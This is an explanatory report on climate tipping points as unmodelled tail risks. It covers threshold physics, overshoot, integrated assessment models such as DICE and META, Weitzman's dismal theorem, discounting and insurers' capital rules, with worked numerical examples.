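# Climate Tipping Points as Unmodelled Tail Risks in Economic and Insurance Planning

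## Tipping points, damage estimates and insurance capital: the basic ideas

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system reorganises through self-amplifying change, often abruptly or irreversibly. Tipping elements are the large parts of the Earth system that have such thresholds, including the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, the Amazon rainforest, tropical coral reefs and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the ocean currents that carry heat north through the Atlantic.

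Most of the models that finance ministries, central banks and insurers use to plan for climate change leave out tipping points or allow for them with a small adjustment. For these planners, tipping is mostly a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that would be far worse than the central estimate. Researchers disagree about how much the omission matters. Some think it makes official loss estimates far too low. Others think focusing on tipping points draws attention away from heat, floods and storms, which are nearer and better understood. The disagreement involves physics, economics and insurance practice.

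### How a system tips

The top of the Greenland ice sheet is cold partly because it is high. When warming melts the surface, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025) uses this as its example of an amplifying feedback, a change whose consequences enlarge it. Other feedbacks damp changes, and they are normally strong enough to keep a system stable. Warming can shift that balance. If an amplifying feedback becomes strong enough that the change would continue even if the warming stopped, the system has tipped. Few amplifying feedbacks get that strong. Tipping can also be slow, and an ice sheet that will take thousands of years to melt has already tipped if its melting now sustains itself.

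The usual picture of a tipping point is a ball in a landscape with two valleys. The ball's position represents the size of the ice sheet. The left valley is a large ice sheet and the right valley is bare rock. Warming makes the left valley shallower but barely moves the ball, so someone watching only the ball would see little to worry about. At the threshold, the left valley disappears and the ball rolls into the right one.

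If the climate then cools to just below the threshold, the left valley reappears, but the ridge keeps the ball in the right valley. Only much deeper cooling, enough to flatten the right valley, would bring the ball back. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that the state of the system depends on its history as well as on today's temperature. It happens in Greenland because bare land lies lower than the top of a thick ice sheet, so snow that would have lasted on the ice sheet melts on the land in summer.

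### How warm, for how long, and how fast

People often confuse three quantities: the level of warming that puts a system at risk, how long warming must stay above that level before the system is committed to change, and how long the change then takes.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, showed why the second of these matters in its own right. They built a simple model of the AMOC with a threshold at 4 °C of warming and ran it along two temperature paths that both end at 1.5 °C. The first path exceeded the threshold by 1 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle. The circulation fell from 9 to 2 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water a second) and never recovered. The second path exceeded the threshold by 2 °C but settled in 1,150 years, and the circulation weakened and then recovered. In the picture of the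 valleys, the ball rolled slowly enough that the ridge rose again in front of it.

For a symmetrical overshoot there is a rule for the safe limit. The system does not tip if

χ < 16τ² / t²

where t is the time above the threshold and τ is the time the system needs to recover from a small disturbance. χ is the peak excess over the threshold, divided by the gap between the threshold and the level at which warming finally settles. Take the AMOC model again, where that gap is 2.5 °C. An excess of 1 °C gives χ = 0.4 and allows about 6.3τ above the threshold, while an excess of 2 °C allows about 4.5τ. Doubling the peak therefore costs less than a third of the allowed time, whereas doubling the time cuts the allowed peak to a quarter.

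Norman Steinert, who worked with Ritchie (2026) on *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*, similarly concludes in an account from the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO that the duration of an overshoot arguably matters even more than its height. He adds that the two are linked, because a higher peak is harder to reverse.

The table gives estimates for the main tipping elements. The thresholds and timescales come from *Tipping Points in the Earth System* (Schleussner, Hoegner and colleagues, 2025), a note for the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors that publishes widely used climate scenarios. The note's timescales combine the time needed above the threshold with the time the change takes to unfold, so the last column adds what Ritchie and colleagues found in their simple models about the time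 needed above the threshold.

| Tipping element | Threshold, °C of sustained warming: central (range) | Timescale, years: central (range) | Safe time above threshold in simple models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | 10 (no range) | – |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) | Centuries (idealised ice cap) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 (500–13,000) | – |
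| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 100 (50–200) | Years to decades |
| AMOC | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | 50 (15–300) | Centuries |
| Boreal permafrost (collapse) | 4.0 (3.0–6.0) | 50 (10–300) | – |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 (4.5–8.7) | 20 (10–100) | – |
| East Antarctic ice sheet | 7.5 (5.0–10.0) | Unknown (10,000 or more) | – |

Planners should treat the AMOC row with caution. It shows centuries of tolerance because Ritchie and colleagues assumed that the circulation collapses over centuries. If the real transition takes 50 years, the central value in the NGFS note, the margin for error is much smaller. Ritchie and colleagues' models also leave out year-to-year variability and take the thresholds as given.

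The thresholds themselves are disputed. The University of Exeter report puts the likely AMOC threshold at around 2 °C, half the central value in the NGFS table, and the threshold for large-scale Amazon degradation at 1.5–2 °C when deforestation adds to the stress. The estimates differ partly because the Exeter figure for the Amazon includes deforestation as well as warming, and partly because the NGFS table rests on work from 2022 to 2024, while the Exeter group gives more weight to later modelling. Both AMOC figures fall within a range of 1.4 to 8 °C, which shows how uncertain the threshold is.

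A tipping element with a low threshold can still be slow to cause damage. Greenland could pass its threshold within a few decades but take millennia to melt. The AMOC may need far more warming to tip, but the change could then be complete within a few decades. Of the elements in the table, only coral reefs combine a low threshold with a fast response.

### Where warming stands now

Thresholds refer to sustained warming, so they should be compared with a long-term average. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put average warming over 2016–2025 at 1.26 °C above the 1850–1900 level, almost all of it caused by people. Because temperatures are rising, a ten-year average lags behind current warming. For 2025 alone, they estimate human-caused warming at 1.37 °C, rising by 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate, it would pass 1.5 °C around 2030.

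Recent months have been much hotter. Warming averaged about 1.47 °C over the first nine months of 2026, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO)'s yearly *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Korea Herald, uses preliminary data from Europe's Copernicus service to put November at 2.05 °C, the first month above 2 °C on record. The previous record was 1.78 °C, in December 2023. A very strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, raised the November figure, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather expects another month or two above 2 °C before the El Niño fades.

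None of this means that long-term warming, the measure used in the table, has passed 2 °C. One hot month has little effect on an ice sheet, but a hot spell can tip a faster system that is already weakened, and coral reefs bleach in individual marine heatwaves. Long-term warming has already reached 1.37 °C, which is above the central estimate of the threshold for reefs, within the ranges for Greenland and West Antarctica, and 0.03 °C below the bottom of the range for the AMOC.

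### From a tonne of carbon to lost output

Economists estimate the cost of climate change with integrated assessment models (IAMs), which link emissions, warming and the economy. In a simple IAM, the modeller assumes a path for population and productivity, which gives economic output. Output and the energy system determine emissions. A small climate model uses emissions to calculate the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and then the rise in global average temperature. An equation called the damage function converts that rise into a share of output lost. The remaining output is available for consumption and investment, and investment helps to determine the next period's output. The modeller can then compare paths with more or less spending on emission cuts.

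Most of the argument about tipping points concerns the damage function. Suppose, for illustration, that the percentage of output lost is 0.25 × T², where T is warming in degrees Celsius. Then warming of 2 °C reduces output by 1%, 3 °C by 2.25% and 4 °C by 4%. The curve steepens but has no sudden jump. Under this function, the damage also disappears if the temperature comes back down, which hysteresis rules out.

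Long-run losses also depend on whether damage reduces the level of output or its growth. A level damage of 2% makes a country 2% poorer in the year it occurs. A growth damage that cuts annual growth from 2% to 1.8% leaves the country about 9% poorer after 50 years than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening.

Modellers also use IAMs to calculate the social cost of carbon (SCC), the present value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They run the model twice, the second time with one extra tonne of emissions, and find the difference in consumption in every later year. They then convert each difference to today's value and add them up. Governments can use the SCC to decide whether a regulation that reduces emissions is worth its cost.

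The conversion to today's value is called discounting, and over long periods it affects the result more than almost anything else. A $1 trillion loss in 2150 is equivalent to a loss in 2026 of about $290 billion at a discount rate of 1% a year, $86 billion at 2%, $26 billion at 3% and $2.4 billion at 5%. A planner who uses 5% should therefore refuse to spend even $3 billion now to prevent that loss, even if it is certain to happen.

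The standard formula for the discount rate, r = ρ + ηg, combines two reasons to discount future losses. The first, ρ, is impatience, or how much less a society cares about people simply because they live later. The second, ηg, reflects growth. If consumption per person grows at rate g, later people will be richer, and η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to them as a result. With ρ at 1%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If a tipping event stopped growth, the rate would drop to 1%, and the loss in 2150 would weigh about eleven times as much. A model that fixes the discount rate in advance rules out by assumption a future that is poorer than expected.

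### What insurers do differently

An IAM can simulate centuries, but a property insurer usually sells cover for one year at a time, so it needs different information.

The core of the premium is the expected loss. If a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cost £50,000, the expected annual loss is £500. The insurer adds its expenses and a return for the investors whose capital backs the policy. If the flood risk doubles, the insurer can charge more at the next renewal or decline to renew. To price a policy for 2027, it needs a good estimate of the odds in 2027, but not in 2100. It commonly gets this estimate from catastrophe models, software that simulates many possible disasters and the insured loss from each. A homeowner with a 25-year mortgage on a building that may stand for a century cannot revise that commitment each year. Life insurers, unlike insurers that renew policies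 annually, make promises that run for decades.

Insurers use premiums to cover claims in ordinary years and hold capital to cover the much larger losses of very bad years. Insurers in the European Union and Britain must hold enough capital to survive a loss that has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded within a year. The industry calls this the 1-in-200-year loss, and statisticians call it the 99.5% Value-at-Risk (VaR). If the odds stay constant and each year is independent, the chance of exceeding this loss at least once in 40 years is about 18%, although the name "1-in-200-year" misleads people into expecting 200 years without one.

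VaR marks a point on the scale of losses and does not measure the size of losses beyond it. Suppose a new kind of catastrophe has a yearly probability of 0.1% and would be worse than anything else the insurer faces. It uses up a fifth of the permitted 0.5%, so the insurer must now hold capital against the 1-in-250-year loss from its other risks, rather than the 1-in-200-year loss. This modest increase is the same whether the new catastrophe would cost the firm twice its capital or fifty times its capital. A regulator who wanted capital requirements to reflect the size of such losses would need a different measure, such as the average loss across the worst 0.5% of years.

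### Four ways a risk drops out of a plan

A tipping point can be missing from a plan because it lies beyond the plan's time horizon, because nobody agrees on its probability, because the model doesn't link the physical change to economic harm, or because averaging hides its effect. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, extending the horizon to 2200 won't capture damage from rising seas if the model doesn't include sea level.

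Capital rules cover the year ahead, and the NGFS scenarios stop at 2100. Schleussner and colleagues give two reasons why those scenarios do not explicitly model the impacts of tipping: long timescales and high uncertainty. Leaving tipping out because of its long timescales is reasonable for some decisions. Schleussner and colleagues expect extreme weather and unexpectedly high warming, rather than tipping, to dominate economic tail risks until about mid-century, so a bank testing five-year loans loses little by ignoring the Greenland ice sheet. The reasoning fails for anyone whose decisions today determine what happens later, because emissions this century could commit the world to metres of sea-level rise after current plans end.

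Economists speak of deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, or on the model that would give them. Schleussner and colleagues cite 2024 modelling by Moeller and others in which current policies bring an almost one-in-two chance of triggering at least one of four major tipping elements by 2300. But that figure comes from a stylised model with very uncertain thresholds, and a risk committee cannot use it to set next year's capital. The risk is then left out of the calculation, which amounts to treating it as zero. In *The Paris Agreement ten years later*, a European Central Bank working paper, Broeders and Mongelli argue instead for acting to keep safe options open where an outcome may be irreversible, even though the odds are poorly known. This principle does not tell a finance ministry how much to spend.

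A model may also give a risk a date and a probability but include no way for it to cause economic harm. An AMOC collapse could cool parts of western Europe by as much as 10 °C and shift rainfall across the world. A damage function based only on global average temperature cannot capture these changes, and might even show a benefit if the collapse slightly lowered that average. The NGFS framework has similar gaps because it does not currently represent sea-level rise, coral reef loss or Amazon dieback.

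Averaging is the hardest of the four to spot, because the risk is formally in the model. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an event that destroys 40% of output. The expected loss is 2%, and a modeller can add that to the damage function at the relevant temperature and correctly report that the model includes tipping points. But the actual loss will be either zero or 40%. A treasury that has set aside money for a 2% loss, the size of a mild recession, will have far too little if the event happens and more than it needs if it doesn't.

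## The DICE model and the argument over catastrophic risk

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built the first version of DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) around 1990, and in 2018 he shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics, largely for this work. DICE is now the most widely used integrated assessment model. The United States and other governments have used it to calculate the social cost of carbon, so its treatment of catastrophe has affected regulations. That treatment consists of one short equation and a few judgements about what to put in it.

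### How DICE turns warming into lost output

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the current version, DICE-2023. Its damage function is

Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

where Ω is the share of world output lost in a given year and T is warming since 1765. The first coefficient is zero. The second is 0.003467, according to Barrage and Nordhaus's 2023 working paper, so the percentage lost is about 0.35 × T².

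The table sets this beside Nordhaus's original function from 1992, which Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, reproduce.

| Warming | Output lost, original DICE | Output lost, DICE-2023 | Part of the DICE-2023 loss that represents tipping points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 °C | 1.3% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 6 °C | 5.3% | 12.5% | 4.0% |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, because Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the function to estimates for 1–4 °C of warming and warn against relying on it above that range. The row still shows how mild the function is. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, a 12.5% loss delays any given level of output by about seven years.

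The smoothness of the damage curve also affects policy. In the run that best balances costs and benefits, warming reaches 2.6 °C in 2100, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that warming goes well past 2 °C in this run because the damage curve has no kink there. A planner who believes in a threshold at 2 °C can impose it as a limit, which raises the 2050 carbon price from $115 to $200 a tonne and lowers the present value of world consumption by about $12 trillion out of $6,659 trillion, or 0.2%. The real cost would be higher, because DICE assumes that every country adopts the same carbon price and enforces it perfectly.

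### Thirty years of allowances for catastrophe

Nordhaus's first damage estimate did not explicitly include catastrophes. He began with a loss of 0.25% of American income at 3 °C of warming, raised it to 1% to cover harms that were hard to measure, and raised it again to 1.33% for the world.

Nordhaus then asked 19 experts, in a survey published in 1994, how likely it was that 3 °C of warming by 2090 would cut world output by a quarter or more. *Expert Consensus on the Economics of Climate Change* (Howard and Sylvan, 2015) reports a mean answer of 4.8% and a median of 0.5%. The mean is nearly ten times the median, which implies that a few respondents thought such a loss was far more likely than most did.

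The estimates split by discipline. In the figures that Roughgarden and Schneider reproduce, natural scientists' best guesses for the total loss at 3 °C averaged 13%. Environmental economists averaged 6.6%, and the other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists, averaged 1.5%. When Nordhaus used the survey to test DICE, he dropped the three highest and three lowest answers, a seemingly neutral rule that removed every natural scientist.

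In 2000, Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer used the survey's odds to add an expected loss from catastrophe to RICE-99, a regional version of the model. As Nordhaus and Boyer (2000) explain in *The DICE-99 Model*, they then chose DICE's damage coefficients so that its optimal carbon tax and emission cuts matched those of RICE-99. The expected loss from catastrophe therefore appeared in DICE only as a slightly larger coefficient, which a reader could not have identified from the equation alone.

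The 2013 version of DICE added 25% to measured damages to cover all those it had not measured, from lost species to catastrophe. Nordhaus acknowledged in the model's manual that the damage function had no sharp thresholds or tipping points. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) quotes this passage critically.

DICE-2023 brought tipping points back as a separate item. Its loss of 3.1% at 3 °C consists of 1.6% from a review of published estimates, 1% for tipping points, and 0.5% that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgement for other omissions. The tipping figure comes from *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, in which Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) simulated eight tipping points together. The figure matches their result at 3 °C, but DICE scales it with the square of temperature, so it reaches 4% at 6 °C, where Dietz and colleagues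 found an average loss of about 1.4%. Using their figure would lower the total loss at 6 °C from 12.5% to about 9.9%. Critics who think DICE understates tipping damage may be right about the true loss, but at 6 °C the model includes nearly three times as much tipping damage as its source.

Other economists tend to expect larger losses. Howard and Sylvan surveyed 365 economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. On average, they expected 3 °C of warming by 2090 to reduce output by about 10%, and they put the chance of losing a quarter of output above 20%, compared with 4.8% in 1994. The difference may be due to two decades of research, to selection, or to both, since only about a third of those invited took part.

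Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, statistically combined 105 estimates from 38 studies. With catastrophic impacts included, they estimate a loss of 12.5% at 3 °C, or 18.5% if warming also slows growth. Catastrophic impacts account for about nine percentage points of each figure. But the coefficient for these impacts is 1.78 with a standard error of 1.86, so the data are compatible with no catastrophic effect or with one three times the estimate.

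### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Allowances of this kind assume that an economist can multiply the chance of a disaster by its cost and add the result to the other costs. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that for climate change the result may not be finite. He called this the dismal theorem and set it out in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

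The argument starts from ignorance about how widely outcomes vary. If losses follow a bell curve of known width, the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. For climate change, researchers have to estimate the width from limited evidence, and a run of mild observations may just be luck. If they know the mean but estimate the width from four observations, the chance of an outcome more than five estimated standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 270. Statisticians call this a fat tail, because the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number makes the curve a bell curve.

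An extra dollar is worth more to people who consume very little. Economists commonly model this with a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being, such as U = −1/C, where C is consumption. The value of an extra dollar, known as marginal utility, is then proportional to 1/C². Someone whose consumption falls to a tenth of its normal level values an extra dollar 100 times as much as before, and someone whose consumption falls to a hundredth values it 10,000 times as much. As consumption nears zero, marginal utility rises without limit.

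Suppose the fat-tailed curve describes how many times consumption falls by a factor of ten. Going from two such falls to four makes an extra dollar 10,000 times as valuable. Far out in the four-observation tail, doubling the distance from the mean lowers the probability density only about 32-fold. Because the dollar's value rises much faster than the probability falls, its expected value across ever worse outcomes is infinite. Under a bell curve of known width, the probability falls fast enough to keep the expected value finite. Taken literally, the infinite result means that people today should give up almost everything to pass one certain dollar to the future.

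A simpler example shows the mechanism without infinite sums. Normal consumption is 1, and there is a 1% chance of a disaster that reduces it to c. With U = −1/C, expected utility is −(0.99 + 0.01/c). A guaranteed consumption of 1 / (0.99 + 0.01/c) gives the same utility, so a certain loss of the difference between that number and 1 would be as bad as the risk. The last column repeats the calculation for U = √C.

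| Consumption lost in the disaster | Expected loss | Equivalent certain loss, U = −1/C | Equivalent certain loss, U = √C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 0.95% | 16% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.999% | 91% | 1.9% |

The expected loss never exceeds 1% of consumption. But if utility is U = −1/C, where C is consumption, people should accept a certain loss three times as large to avoid a disaster that destroys 99% of consumption as they should to avoid one that destroys 95%.

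### How much of the theorem survives

With U = √C, a 1% chance of losing all consumption is no worse than a certain loss of 2%. Both utility functions describe people who dislike risk. They differ mainly near zero consumption, where there is almost no behaviour to observe. Nordhaus attacked this weak point in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), concluding that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the shape of the uncertainty and the degree of risk aversion. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he agreed that tail events need careful analysis but found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis stops applying.

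There is also the common-sense objection that no society behaves as if its preferences followed −1/C all the way to zero. Such a society would give up everything it had to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of zero consumption, for example from an asteroid.

Another reply is that the infinite sum becomes finite if the modeller assumes that consumption cannot fall below some floor. But the choice of floor then largely determines the answer. In the table, the worst case is equivalent to a guaranteed loss of 16% with a floor of 5% of normal consumption, and 50% with a floor of 1%. Nobody can determine the right floor from evidence. Weitzman knew that a floor removed the infinity, and his theorem describes what happens as the floor drops towards zero. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas behind fat tails than about the particular form he gave them.

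The theorem's basic ideas are more robust than its infinite result. Ten years before the theorem, Roughgarden and Schneider had shown that rare outcomes can dominate a finite calculation. They fitted a probability curve to the answers of each of 18 respondents in Nordhaus's survey, pooled the curves, and ran DICE 1,000 times with damage functions drawn from the pool. In the original model, the recommended tax was about $5 per tonne of carbon in 1995, or $1.40 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In the new runs, the most common result was close to zero, but the median was $23 and the mean $40, and one run in twenty gave about $193 or more. Higher average damages explain only a third of the gap between $5 and $40, and the rest comes from how the model responds to occasional catastrophic draws.

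*High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) describes a similar test, which put fat-tailed distributions for warming and damages into an IAM. Welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails. But the rate of time preference still mattered under some plausible assumptions, so the old argument about discounting remains relevant, even though some economists had suggested that catastrophic risk made it irrelevant.

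Cost-benefit analysis can therefore give an answer, but it depends on damages at temperatures for which there is hardly any evidence. Howard notes in *Omitted Damages* that the main SCC models extrapolate from small temperature changes because no damage estimates exist for large ones. A finance ministry thus has reason to ask how much the recommended carbon price moves when the tail changes, and to distrust any single figure that comes without that information.

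### Tipping as a yearly risk

Other models replace the smooth allowance with a random tipping event. Each year the system has some probability of tipping, called the hazard rate, which rises with temperature. After tipping, the climate or the economy is permanently worse. The modeller then looks for the best policy given this risk, taking into account that people can also adjust their decisions after tipping.

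An invented example shows where the carbon price comes from. Suppose the yearly chance of tipping is 0.2% for each degree of warming above 1 °C, warming stays at 2 °C, and tipping would permanently remove 10% of a $100 trillion economy. The chance of tipping within a century is then 18%. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 trillionths of a degree, which slightly raises the risk in every later year. If the discount rate is two percentage points higher than economic growth, this extra risk adds about $19 to the carbon price, on top of the ordinary damage from the tonne. Doubling the loss from tipping would double the $19. Narrowing the gap between the discount rate and growth to one point would instead raise it to more than $60.

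Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, built a full model of this kind around a threshold at an unknown temperature. Whenever warming reaches a new high and nothing tips, their policymaker learns that this level is safe. Tipping changes how the climate responds to later emissions, for example by strengthening warming feedbacks, rather than destroying output directly. The risk lowers optimal peak warming by up to 0.5 °C. Their 2016 paper, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, includes three tipping points that change one another's probability. Together these nearly double today's optimal carbon tax and reduce peak warming by about 1 °C.

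Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, found a much larger effect. When they included five interacting tipping points, with odds taken from a survey of experts, the SCC rose from $15 to $116 a tonne.

The two teams model tipping risk differently. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, only further warming can trigger a tipping point, so the risk ends when warming stops. In Cai, Lenton and Lontzek's model, the risk continues for as long as the world stays warm, so a long enough period at 2 °C will almost certainly trigger one. Neither model exactly fits the physics of slow systems. Ritchie and colleagues found that an ice sheet or ocean circulation can spend some time beyond its threshold and still recover if the temperature falls soon enough.

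Attitudes to risk matter at least as much. The rise from $15 to $116 combines the effects of tipping points and a change in the policymaker's preferences, so it overstates the effect of tipping points alone. In the standard discounting formula, η represents both dislike of risk and dislike of inequality between generations. Raising η to make the policymaker more cautious also raises the discount rate in a growing economy, which reduces the weight given to distant disasters. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek used a utility function that separates the two attitudes, so their policymaker can be more averse to risk without discounting future disasters more heavily.

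DICE-2023 discounts the benefits of cutting emissions in a way that suits ordinary damages better than tipping. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that emission cuts pay off somewhat better when the economy is doing well, so they treat them as a moderately risky investment and discount their benefits at 4.5% a year in the near term, well above the risk-free rate of 2%. That is reasonable if damages grow in proportion to output. But if the main danger is a catastrophe that makes the world poor, emission cuts would, like insurance, pay off most when people have least, which would justify a discount rate of 2% or lower. At a constant 2%, DICE-2023 gives an SCC of $176 a tonne for 2020, compared with $66 in its baseline run.

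The size of the loss is the weakest input. Kopits, Marten and Wolverton (2013), in *Moving Forward with Incorporating “Catastrophic” Climate Change into Policy Analysis*, reviewed how economists had modelled climate catastrophes. They found that economists had modelled very different events similarly and had misunderstood the timescales in the scientific literature, where an "abrupt" change may take decades or millennia, so the modelled events did not resemble the ones that worried scientists. In later hazard-rate models, modellers addressed part of this criticism by assigning different tipping points their own odds and effects, but they still had to assume how much output would be lost in each event. The next step was to calculate that loss from the physical changes themselves.

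## The 2021 model of eight tipping points

Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner attempted this in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, the source of DICE-2023's tipping allowance. They found 52 papers that put an economic cost on at least one tipping point. Many were too stylised to calibrate against climate science. In one, the climate suddenly became more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and in another an arbitrary share of world output disappeared. Only 21 papers represented the physical process behind the tipping point, even in simplified form. In one of these, a 2019 study of Greenland, Nordhaus built a simple model of the melting ice sheet and connected it to DICE.

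Dietz and colleagues copied the tipping equations from ten studies into a single model, META (Model for Economic Tipping point Analysis), keeping the original structure and parameters wherever they could. Averaging the 21 results would have made little sense because each paper covered one or a few tipping points and used its own IAM, emissions path and discount rate. Some papers also reported the cost of an extra tonne of emissions, while others reported total costs. Using a single model makes the results comparable, but any error in the original studies is now in META.

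### How META works

META starts from standard scenarios of emissions, population and growth. The main results use RCP4.5, a medium-emissions scenario. A simple climate model calculates global warming, and statistical relationships convert that into a temperature for each of 180 countries. Each country has its own damage function, based on Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's 2015 study of how economic growth has varied with temperature. Warming helps countries colder than an optimum temperature and hurts the rest. META calculates coastal damage from rising seas separately.

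The tipping modules feed into this chain at different points. Four describe gradual processes, such as permafrost releasing more carbon as the world warms. The other four describe random events with a hazard rate that rises with temperature. These events can still have slow consequences. For example, the sea rises gradually once the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to disintegrate.

Permafrost thaw of this kind is a feedback without a threshold, so it isn't a tipping point under a strict definition. Dietz and colleagues included such processes because leaving them out would have ignored large costs. This is sensible for estimating damage, but it means that about a third of their headline result comes from permafrost.

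They ran the model 10,000 times. Each run used new values for uncertain quantities, such as how strongly economic output responds to temperature, and the random events happened in different years or not at all. They calculated the SCC for carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, counting its effects up to 2200.

### What each tipping point adds

| Tipping point | Type of module | What it changes in META | SCC, 2020 dollars per tonne | Change in SCC |
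|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52.03 | – |
| Ocean methane hydrates | Random event | Methane emissions | 58.85 | +13.1% |
| Permafrost | Gradual | Carbon dioxide and methane emissions | 56.41 | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Random event | Sea level | 53.57 | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | Gradual | Sea level | 52.97 | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | Gradual, with random variation | India's output | 52.70 | +1.3% |
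| Amazon dieback | Random event | Carbon dioxide emissions | 52.07 | +0.1% |
| AMOC slowdown | Random event | National temperatures | 51.28 | −1.4% |
| Loss of snow and sea ice | Gradual | Heat absorbed from sunlight | 51.14 | −1.7% |
| All eight | – | – | 64.80 | +24.5% |

Two sources of greenhouse gas, methane hydrates and permafrost, account for 21.5 of the 24.5 percentage points. Hydrates are ice-like solids in the seabed that contain methane and can break down when the water above them warms.

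The figure for the Amazon is low because META includes no cost of losing the forest other than that of the carbon it releases. In the module, the forest releases 50 billion tonnes of carbon over the 50 years after tipping, equal to about five years of emissions from fossil fuels and industry.

The ice-sheet modules produce less sea-level rise than the more detailed models that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviewed in 2013, so these figures are probably too low as well. In *Economic impacts of melting of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, Dietz and Koninx (2022) used a newer ice model and found that melting across Antarctica raises the SCC by an expected 7% under low to medium emissions.

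The AMOC figure is negative because META counts only the cooling that a slowdown brings to countries around the North Atlantic, which offsets some of their warming. A slowdown would also reduce the amount of carbon dioxide the ocean absorbs. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo (2025) found in *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake and increases the social cost of carbon* that this effect alone raises the SCC by 0.5–1.63%, roughly enough to cancel the benefit of the cooling.

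Standard climate models assume that each degree of warming exposes about the same amount of dark land and water, which absorbs more sunlight. In META, this effect weakens as the snow and ice run out. The figure for snow and ice is negative because long-run warming is therefore slightly lower than the standard assumption implies. This is a correction to ordinary climate physics and has little to do with tipping.

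The tipping points also affect one another, for example when methane from the seabed speeds up the thawing of permafrost. The six that raise the SCC increase it by 28.9% when modelled together, compared with 27.6% when their separate effects are added up. When the AMOC and snow-and-ice modules are also included, the interactions cancel out.

The percentages are more reliable than the dollar values. The current version of META, which Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo used, has a newer climate module and discounts the future less heavily, so the $52 and $65 figures are out of date. When Dietz and colleagues varied the discounting assumptions, the percentage increase from tipping stayed fairly stable, except in one case involving attitudes to risk.

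### Losses that fade and losses that compound

META can apply level damages, growth damages or a mixture of the two. Dietz and colleagues do this by changing the income from which each country starts the year:

ȳ = φ × y₀ + (1 − φ) × y

Here y₀ is what the country's income per person would have been last year without climate change, y is what it actually was, and ȳ is the starting point to which the model applies this year's growth and damage. If φ = 1, the country starts every year as though past damage had never happened, so each year's damage lowers income only in that year. If φ = 0, it starts from its actual income and all damage compounds. The main results use φ = 0.5 because Dietz and colleagues thought the evidence too weak to favour either assumption.

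Suppose climate change takes 1% off a country's income every year for 80 years. With φ = 1, the country ends up 1% poorer than it would have been. With φ = 0.5 it ends up 2% poorer, and with φ = 0.1 about 9%. With φ = 0 the loss keeps growing, and the country ends up 55% poorer. When φ is above zero, the country recovers some of the loss each year, so the total levels off at roughly the yearly damage divided by φ.

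This explains why the results change little over most of the range of φ and then change sharply. At φ = 0 the SCC is thousands of dollars, and tipping points raise it by 87%. Compounding would inflate ordinary damage too, so it doesn't fully explain why the percentage added by tipping points rises. One likely reason is that a burst of methane warms the world only temporarily. Under level damages the economic loss ends soon after the warming does, but under growth damages a few bad decades leave a country permanently poorer. Compounding also makes countries much poorer in the worst runs, so each further dollar lost counts for more.

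The 87% is best read as an extreme case. A later defence of the model by its creators states that the latest evidence does not support pure growth damages. But a small persistent effect is hard to distinguish from no effect in a few decades of economic data, and the difference between φ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1 matters greatly over a century.

### The spread around the average

The average increase of 24.5% is higher than both the median (18.8%) and the 75th percentile (22.5%) because a few extreme runs pull it up. In one run in 200, the increase is more than 132%.

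Those runs count for more when the policymaker is more averse to risk. Raising η, the risk-aversion parameter, from 1.5 to 2 lifts the average increase to 58.2%, but the median only to 22.0%. As in Weitzman's argument, a few terrible outcomes dominate the sum, although here the sum is finite.

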